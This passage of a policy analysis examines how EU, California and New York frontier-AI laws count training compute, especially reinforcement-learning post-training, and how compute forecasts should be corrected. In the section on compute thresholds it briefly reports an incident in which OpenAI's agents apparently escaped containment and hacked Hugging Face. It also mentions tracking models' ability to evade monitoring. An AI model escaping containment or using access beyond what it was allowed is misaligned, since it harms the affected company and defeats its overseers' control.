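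Pachocki's and Kaplan's positions partly overlap. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining as one weakness of his proposal, and Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Any limit on pretraining alone would also need a definition of pretraining. Kaplan points out that a developer could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where a test of the base model wouldn't detect it. Published values of r would then rise even if the developer did the same training as before.

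## What the law counts: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York set thresholds for total training compute, so they have mostly avoided having to define pretraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) counts towards the total in the EU and California, and probably in New York. A developer therefore can't get under a threshold by moving compute from pretraining to RL.

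For a model near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, whether the law applies can still depend on how the developer counts rollouts, whether it trained specialist models first, and whether it converts GPU-hours to FLOP correctly. California's threshold is ten times higher, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it.

### The EU's counting rules

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this category if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to a recital to the Act, that total includes compute used to improve the model before deployment, such as for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL isn't listed, but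 these are only examples.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the detail. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially any that contributes directly to updating its parameters. The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts, but both generating attempts and learning from them fit this rule. Discarded rollouts almost certainly count too, since the guidelines require a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10 to count the compute for all 100.

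Providers can leave out the compute used for failed experiments, exploratory research, evaluations, and generating publicly available synthetic data. They can also leave out the compute used to train reward models and any parent model whose abilities they distil into the new one. The guidelines don't mention the compute for running a reward model or a judge during RL, but it probably counts under the general rule.

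Excluding parent models could remove a lot of RL compute from the total. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on worked solutions from R1-Zero, so it could probably leave out R1-Zero's training and count only the generation of those solutions. In GPU-hours, that would lower R1's post-training ratio, r, from 5.5% to 1.7%. For V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models with RL and distilled them into the final model, so it could leave out the specialists' RL too. If a developer instead averaged the specialists' parameters to make the final model, it would have to count the compute used to train the specialists.

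These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. RL therefore counts, but SB 53 has nothing like the Commission's annex on how to count compute. It doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded rollouts, teacher models or experiments.

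| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| RL | Counts under the general rule | Counts by name |
| Discarded rollouts | Almost certainly counts | Not mentioned, but probably part of RL |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
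| Failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned, but probably outside the "training run" |

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The original version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, and to some models distilled from them. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, reports that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule. Cooley describes the new definition as following California's, which suggests that RL counts as it does under California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

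Removing the distillation rule matters because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes little compute. Under the original version, the law could apply to a student of a frontier model even if training the student took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Now it can apply only if the student's own training reaches 10²⁶ operations.

Illinois has a frontier AI law too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

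### How post-training can take a model over the threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If r is 0.04, the total is 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, comfortably below the EU threshold. If r is 0.5, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption of systemic risk applies. In general, a model with pretraining compute P passes a threshold T when

r > T/P − 1.

For this model, that means r above 0.43. The table applies the same formula to other models, with pretraining compute estimated from their active parameters and training tokens.

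| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | r needed to pass 10²⁵ | r needed to pass 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.0 | 29 |
| 7 × 10²⁴ (the example) | 0.43 | 13 |
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.03 | 9.3 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Already above | 1 |

V4-Pro is so close to the EU threshold that post-training could easily determine whether it crosses. DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training at more than 10% of pretraining cost. If V4-Pro's ratio is 10% in FLOP, its total is 1.07 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the 10% refers to chip-hours, and RL uses the chips a fifth as fully as pretraining does, r in FLOP is 0.02 and the total is 9.9 × 10²⁴, below it. The estimate of V4-Pro's pretraining compute isn't accurate enough to distinguish these cases. The difference would matter to a developer of open models, because the Act exempts such models from some documentation duties only if they don't have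 systemic risk.

The guidelines also accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, an estimate made with r = 0.04 would stay below the threshold even if the true compute were 30% higher. But if the provider's estimate of r is between about 0.1 and 0.43, the true total could be above the threshold while the reported total is below it.

### When the developer knows and must notify

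The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins, because they plan compute that far ahead. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring actual and expected compute.

For the model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the deadline depends on how the developer arrives at r = 0.5:

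1. If it plans that much post-training from the start, it knows before pretraining begins and has two weeks from then to notify.
2. If it plans for r = 0.04 but later approves a much longer RL run because the model keeps improving, the two weeks start when it approves the extension.
3. If it simply keeps training without a fixed end point, the two weeks start at the latest when post-training reaches 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 86% of the way to r = 0.5.

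The second and third cases are likely to become more common as r grows. A developer usually decides the length of a pretraining run in advance, but can extend RL for as long as scores keep rising and useful tasks remain.

Post-training after release probably counts too. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after starting the main pretraining run as development of the same model, and asks providers to monitor compute throughout that model's life. A provider could object that the recital refers only to work before deployment.

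A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue, with its notification, that the model isn't among the most advanced and so shouldn't count as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

SB 53 has no equivalent two-week notice. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that extends its RL and unexpectedly passes the threshold may therefore have no duty to tell the state until it releases the model, unless a serious incident happens first.

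### Equal GPU-time can give different legal results

The thresholds are all set in operations, but many developers measure compute in GPU-hours. The Commission's hardware-based method converts GPU-hours to operations by multiplying chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Utilisation can differ between pretraining and RL, so a developer should apply the method to each separately.

If the developer of the example model spends as much GPU-time on RL as on pretraining, at the same utilisation, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. The next table uses the more realistic assumptions made earlier for Grok 4. Its last column is for cases where a different company does the RL, and applies the EU's rule that a modification counts as major when it adds more than a third of the original compute.

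| RL's utilisation relative to pretraining | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | More than a third added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.44 | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 0.14 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The same chips running for the same time can put a developer on either side of both rules, depending on their utilisation. A developer with good records can measure this, but outsiders usually can't.

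The Commission's other method, counting operations from the model's architecture, can undercount compute. Its simplified formula is the usual one for pretraining, 6 × N × T, which leaves out the generation of rollouts. *Divergent Paths* reports that generation took 89% of the FLOP in training an agent. If the example model had r = 0.5 and generation took the same share of its post-training compute, counting only the learning step would give a total of 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10²⁵.

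The guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Generating rollouts with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic may cost less, but it counts just as much toward the threshold.

### Modifying another company's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties in the EU, if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

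The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data only have to cover the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models.

The European Commission expected few companies to reach a third, and its *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. But large-scale RL on open models has made it realistic, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably far exceeded a third.

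If the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. For the example model, that would lower the threshold from 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of about 70.

The guidelines are also ambiguous about rollouts. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute more narrowly, as compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. That plainly includes the learning step and probably excludes discarded rollouts, and it could be read to exclude generation altogether. Suppose a company uses as many FLOP on RL as went into training the original model, with 89% of them for generation. Its compute is three times the threshold if everything counts, but a third of the threshold if only learning counts.

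The guidelines don't address several modifications in a row. If one company added 30% to a model's training compute and a second company then added 30% to the new total, the final model would have used 69% more compute than the original. Neither company would become a provider under the one-third rule.

SB 53 has no such rule, and its definitions may leave a gap. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute it "has used, or intends to use" itself. Read literally, this definition covers neither company. New York's law also does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

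### Do the thresholds assume progress through pretraining?

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major law on frontier AI relied on the assumption that progress comes mainly from scaling up pretraining. In January 2025, when pretraining seemed to be running into limits, he warned that these laws could become ineffective just as new methods increased the risks. He doubted that the EU threshold would capture the real source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpreted the phrase about cumulative compute quite broadly.

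Six months later the Commission interpreted it broadly enough to include RL and private synthetic data. This answers Caputo's objection about what counts, but not the larger objection that a small amount of compute can make a big difference to a model's abilities. R1-Zero's RL added less than half a percent to V3's pretraining FLOP and produced a much better reasoner. Even if all its training compute were counted, R1-Zero would be at about a third of the EU threshold. These laws also count only training compute, so their thresholds don't capture gains from using more compute when a finished model answers.

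Pretraining has recovered since Caputo wrote, at least at OpenAI, so its decline is no longer a good reason to abandon compute thresholds, and algorithmic progress is a better one. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed how little compute most of the year's Claude models had used and argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models. According to IT之家, he also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without much larger training runs. He wants regulators to consider models' capabilities and the pace of AI-accelerated research as well as compute.

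McCandlish cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of what the compute threshold had missed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the company, and that California decided this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But a lower compute threshold might not have made the hack reportable, because SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its other categories of incident are also narrow.

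### Proposals to lower the threshold

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the compute threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply the rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development annually. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may take less compute to train over time. McCandlish thinks the lower compute threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently.

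Lowering the threshold would also make disputes about post-training less important for the largest developers. If a model uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and r is 5.7, its pretraining alone takes 1.3 × 10²⁵, so it exceeds the lower threshold even without the RL. The disputes would instead concern smaller models, like the one with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, and many of their developers would be exempt under Anthropic's revenue and spending tests.

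On 7 December, California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ and place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. SB 53 already requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

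A lower threshold may also become outdated quickly. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 made compute about three times as effective. If that happened every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about two years of progress.

### Compute as a first filter

The best case for keeping compute thresholds is that regulators need some way to decide which models to examine, because testing every model for dangerous capabilities would take far more staff than they have. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but can test its capabilities only after some training. Caputo acknowledges these advantages too. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy that governments can track, and thresholds have kept the burden on large companies rather than on users.

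Used this way, a threshold doesn't have to measure danger precisely. Its errors matter less if regulators can correct them, as they can in the EU. A provider can contest the presumption for a model that isn't especially capable, and the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power to designate models with US bills, which often combine a high compute threshold with a test of revenue or cost. SB 53 leaves less room for correction because a model below 10²⁶ operations is outside most of its duties, however capable it is.

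backslashN's worry is that frontier training may soon need so little compute that the filter fails. International agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters would then miss dangerous projects. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threefold improvement would still leave an equally capable model needing 10²⁶.

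A high post-training ratio makes the filter harder for outsiders to check. They can often estimate pretraining compute from published figures, but few developers publish how many rollouts they generated and discarded. In the EU, a notification has to include the total compute in FLOP and how it was calculated. If the Commission also asked for GPU-hours and utilisation at each stage, it could check the RL figure, which is likely to have the largest errors.

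## Forecasts built on pretraining compute and how to correct them

Regulators who rely on a compute threshold need to know how many models will pass it, and when. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending the trend in training compute, and most of their data come from years when post-training was a few percent of the total or less. Leaving post-training out changes the dates only slightly. If it grows to match pretraining in FLOP, total compute nearly doubles, but only once, so models pass a threshold about six months earlier.

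The error is larger in forecasts of model capabilities. A forecaster who counts only pretraining will attribute the gains from extra reinforcement learning (RL) to better algorithms, and may then expect those gains to continue at the same rate after further growth in RL becomes expensive.

### What three forecasts count

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. Epoch's database, which the trend is based on, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. But the database lists training compute for 1,429 models and fine-tuning compute for only 260, so many of the training compute figures probably cover only pretraining.

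Epoch AI's method of estimating compute partly determines whether an entry includes post-training. Multiplying parameters by pretraining tokens leaves post-training out, while an estimate from chip-hours includes whatever those hours covered. When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. RL raises benchmark scores, so this method could overestimate a reasoning model's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is meant to cover all of training, so adding post-training to it would count the RL twice.

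In an earlier version of the trend, including or excluding two RL-heavy systems substantially changed the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) found that compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year. After about three years, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of two, which is as large as the correction needed if post-training compute equals pretraining compute.

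Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass the legal thresholds. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, both with 90% confidence. They assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training, which they define to include post-training. If r rises, the training budget is split differently but stays the same size, so this forecast needs no correction for parity.

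The third forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean estimates how a leading company, modelled on OpenAI, would divide its compute, and he assumes that post-training compute matches pretraining compute from 2025. The table converts his percentages into r. Its last column adds the compute for synthetic data, which he lists separately but expects to be used largely for post-training.

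| Period | Pretraining, share of all compute | Post-training, share of all compute | r | r with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24% | 16% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 | 16% | 24% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Early 2027 | 3% | 27% | 9 | 18 |
| Late 2027 | 1% | 19% | 19 | 41 |

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. Judging by SemiAnalysis's later estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic, his r was probably too high for 2024 and too low for the end of 2026. He also converts all chip time to FLOP at the same utilisation. If utilisation during RL were a fifth of that during pretraining, his r of 1.5 for 2026 would be 0.3 in FLOP.

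### Correcting totals and dates

Suppose a forecaster fitted a trend when the post-training ratio was r₀, and it has since risen to r₁. For the same pretraining compute, the total is now (1 + r₁)/(1 + r₀) times as large. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a model passes any given threshold earlier by

12 × ln[(1 + r₁)/(1 + r₀)] / ln g months.

Starting from r₀ = 0.04, the correction is:

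| New r, in FLOP | Total multiplied by | Months earlier, growth of 4× a year | 5× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| 5.7 | 6.4 | 16 | 14 | 55 |

For example, suppose a developer's largest pretraining run uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2027, and its pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Its models pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in early November if r = 0.04, and in mid-May if r = 1.

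If the developer reached parity only in GPU-hours, and r in FLOP was 0.2, the date would move by just over a month.

The last column of the table shows the case where compute grows much more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth will be three to four times slower after 2027–2029, which would reduce a fourfold annual increase to about 1.5-fold. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. With slower growth, the same change in r matters more because pretraining compute takes longer to grow by the same factor.

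Forecasters can also overcorrect. If r rises from 0.04 to 1 over two years while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, total compute grows 5.5-fold a year. Extending that trend for another three years assumes that r keeps rising. If r stays at 1 while pretraining compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the forecast will overestimate total compute by a factor of 2.7. Forecasting pretraining compute and r separately is safer.

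The opposite problem arises if the fourfold growth applies to a developer's whole training budget. The same rise in r then limits pretraining growth to 2.9-fold a year. A series that counts only pretraining would show a slowdown even though the whole budget was growing as planned.

Including post-training compute moderately raises the projected number of models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and 80 a year later. It assumed that compute would grow 4.6-fold a year, and it counted a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. If those figures covered only pretraining, and every model then used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the projection for the start of 2027 would rise from 30 to between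 40 and 45. That is an upper limit, because some developers use far less compute for post-training than for pretraining. Epoch AI's scenarios for that date range from 10 to 80 models.

The correction is also smaller than the uncertainty about individual models. Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three, and "speculative" if it could be off by a factor of 31. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP probably affects the count more than parity does, and in the opposite direction.

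### Mistaking more RL for better algorithms

Many forecasts of AI capabilities use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new model needs only a third of the compute to match an old one, its software is three times as efficient. Researchers usually can't measure efficiency directly, so they attribute to software whatever improvement the compute figures don't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three well-known estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year.

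This method goes wrong when r changes. If pretraining compute stays the same and r rises from 0.04 to 1, RL compute grows 25-fold while the total roughly doubles. On Toby Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The 25-fold increase in RL is therefore equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 25^(1/3), or about 2.9. A forecaster who counts only pretraining would conclude that algorithms had become 2.9 times as efficient, which is about a year of progress at the usual rate.

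Projecting that gain forward makes the error grow. If the true rate of software progress is threefold a year and the rise in r takes two years, software appears to improve 5.1-fold a year. If pretraining compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute seems to grow about 20-fold a year instead of 12-fold. An ability actually three years away then looks two and a half years away, and one six years away looks five.

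Ord's exchange rate is very uncertain, and some of the gain does come from better methods. R1-Zero, for example, improved greatly with very little RL compute. The misattribution becomes serious when developers later scale up a method they already have.

Something similar may have happened before. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who kept scaling up the transformer would therefore have seen efficiency rise without inventing anything new. Ho warns that the experiments were small and that applying them to frontier models means extrapolating very far.

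Ho also writes that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. His best guess for software progress, counting all training compute, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on a broad capability index and gets a higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. Later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, so some of that progress may come from RL compute missing from Epoch's figures. A commenter on the paper points out that estimates based on pretraining have the opposite bias, since they leave out real improvements in post-training and distillation.

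### Which abilities a pretraining forecast gets wrong

The size of the error depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, from pretraining compute alone, how well a model could do after post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They fitted these limits to older open models and tested them on newer ones.

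The limits held up well on four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, where the share of newer models above them was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In mathematics, the limit for a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising. Base models were close to the limit on a broad knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, where post-training can improve them more. The main tests of stability end in March 2025, before large-scale RL was common in open models, so the four stable limits may have changed since.

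Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar pattern at the frontier. Progress sped up on three measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. There was no clear acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models in a setting that RL has not focused on, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

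Forecasts based on pretraining compute may therefore still work for factual knowledge. They are least reliable for mathematics and programming, including the programming that matters for automating AI research.

### What happens to the gain at parity

While r was small, developers could increase RL compute much faster than their total compute budgets. Epoch AI's convergence argument shows that this becomes impossible around parity. Another 25-fold increase, from r = 1 to r = 25, would multiply total compute by 13 even if pretraining compute stayed constant. A budget growing fourfold a year would take 22 months to cover that, compared with less than six months for the first 25-fold increase.

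If r then stays constant, pretraining and RL compute grow at the same rate, and pretraining compute again becomes a reasonable proxy for both. A forecaster should keep the improvement that RL has already brought but remove the part of the growth rate that came from the rise in r.

Frontier progress has shown no sign of this slowdown so far. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Under most of the assumptions considered earlier for OpenAI, RL compute should have caught up with total training compute by then. Either RL compute started further below total training compute than those estimates suggest, or something other than growth in RL compute is now driving progress.

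Several factors could explain this. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026, so better base models probably explain some of it. Ho thinks better data, which would include better RL tasks, explains much of the recent progress that came without much growth in training compute. Developers can also let models write longer answers, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

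AI systems could also do more of the research themselves. Whether this would lead to runaway progress depends partly on how much AI can improve through better software without more compute. Epoch AI's Ho notes that some analyses assume software progress of only threefold a year, and that a higher rate makes runaway progress look more likely. But if part of the higher rate came from more RL compute, automated researchers couldn't reproduce that part with better ideas alone.

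### Final training runs and the rest of R&D

Even a complete figure for pretraining and post-training leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
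|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model from its FLOP, the chips' likely utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They matched spending to models released a quarter later, because companies use the compute before they release the model. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

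MiniMax's figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on them.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use the chips less fully.

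Dean's forecast was nearly right about total compute but appears to have overestimated the size of training runs. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which averages about 900,000 if growth was steady. Dean also expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, probably used 0.6 to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Even if post-training used as much compute as pretraining, the total would be at most 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

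The difference probably arises because Dean gave 40% of the compute to training runs and only 4–6% to research experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D. If final runs were still 9.6% of R&D compute, they used about 5% of the company's total. Five percent of Dean's 2025 budget of 10²⁸ FLOP is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all final runs together, an eighth of what he gave to training runs. The comparison is rough, because Dean's training runs could include some that never led to a released model.

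Kumar and Manning also assume that 40% of compute goes to training. If only 10% went to the final runs of released models, each model would have a quarter of the compute and, with fourfold annual growth, models would pass a given threshold a year later. That delay is twice as large as the correction for parity between post-training and pretraining, which moves the date earlier. But three companies are too few to set a figure for the whole industry.

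### Choosing what to forecast

OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 shows how far apart the possible measures can be:

| Measure | Change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute of the model | Fell, probably by 40% or more |
| Final training run | Probably fell |
| R&D compute | Rose, perhaps 2.7-fold |
| All compute in use at year's end | Rose 4.5-fold |

The first row assumes that GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base model. The third row combines Epoch AI's estimate that R&D compute spending rose from $5 billion to $9 billion with its finding that chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Anyone extending the pretraining trend in 2025 would have predicted stagnation, just before OpenAI greatly increased pretraining compute for Astra.

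For a legal threshold, the right quantity is the FLOP used in the final training run, plus anything else the law counts, such as generating synthetic data. Pretraining compute helps predict the quality of the base model. R&D compute is probably the best of these measures for forecasting what frontier models will be able to do, because it includes the experiments that improve algorithms and the many that RL needs, and it doesn't depend on where a developer draws the line between pretraining and post-training.

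Few companies disclose their R&D compute, and nobody has established how reliably it predicts capabilities. It is also a poor guide to how quickly others can follow. Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who learns what worked can skip many of the experiments and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Forecasting when a second developer will reach some ability therefore also requires the cost of the final run, including the RL.
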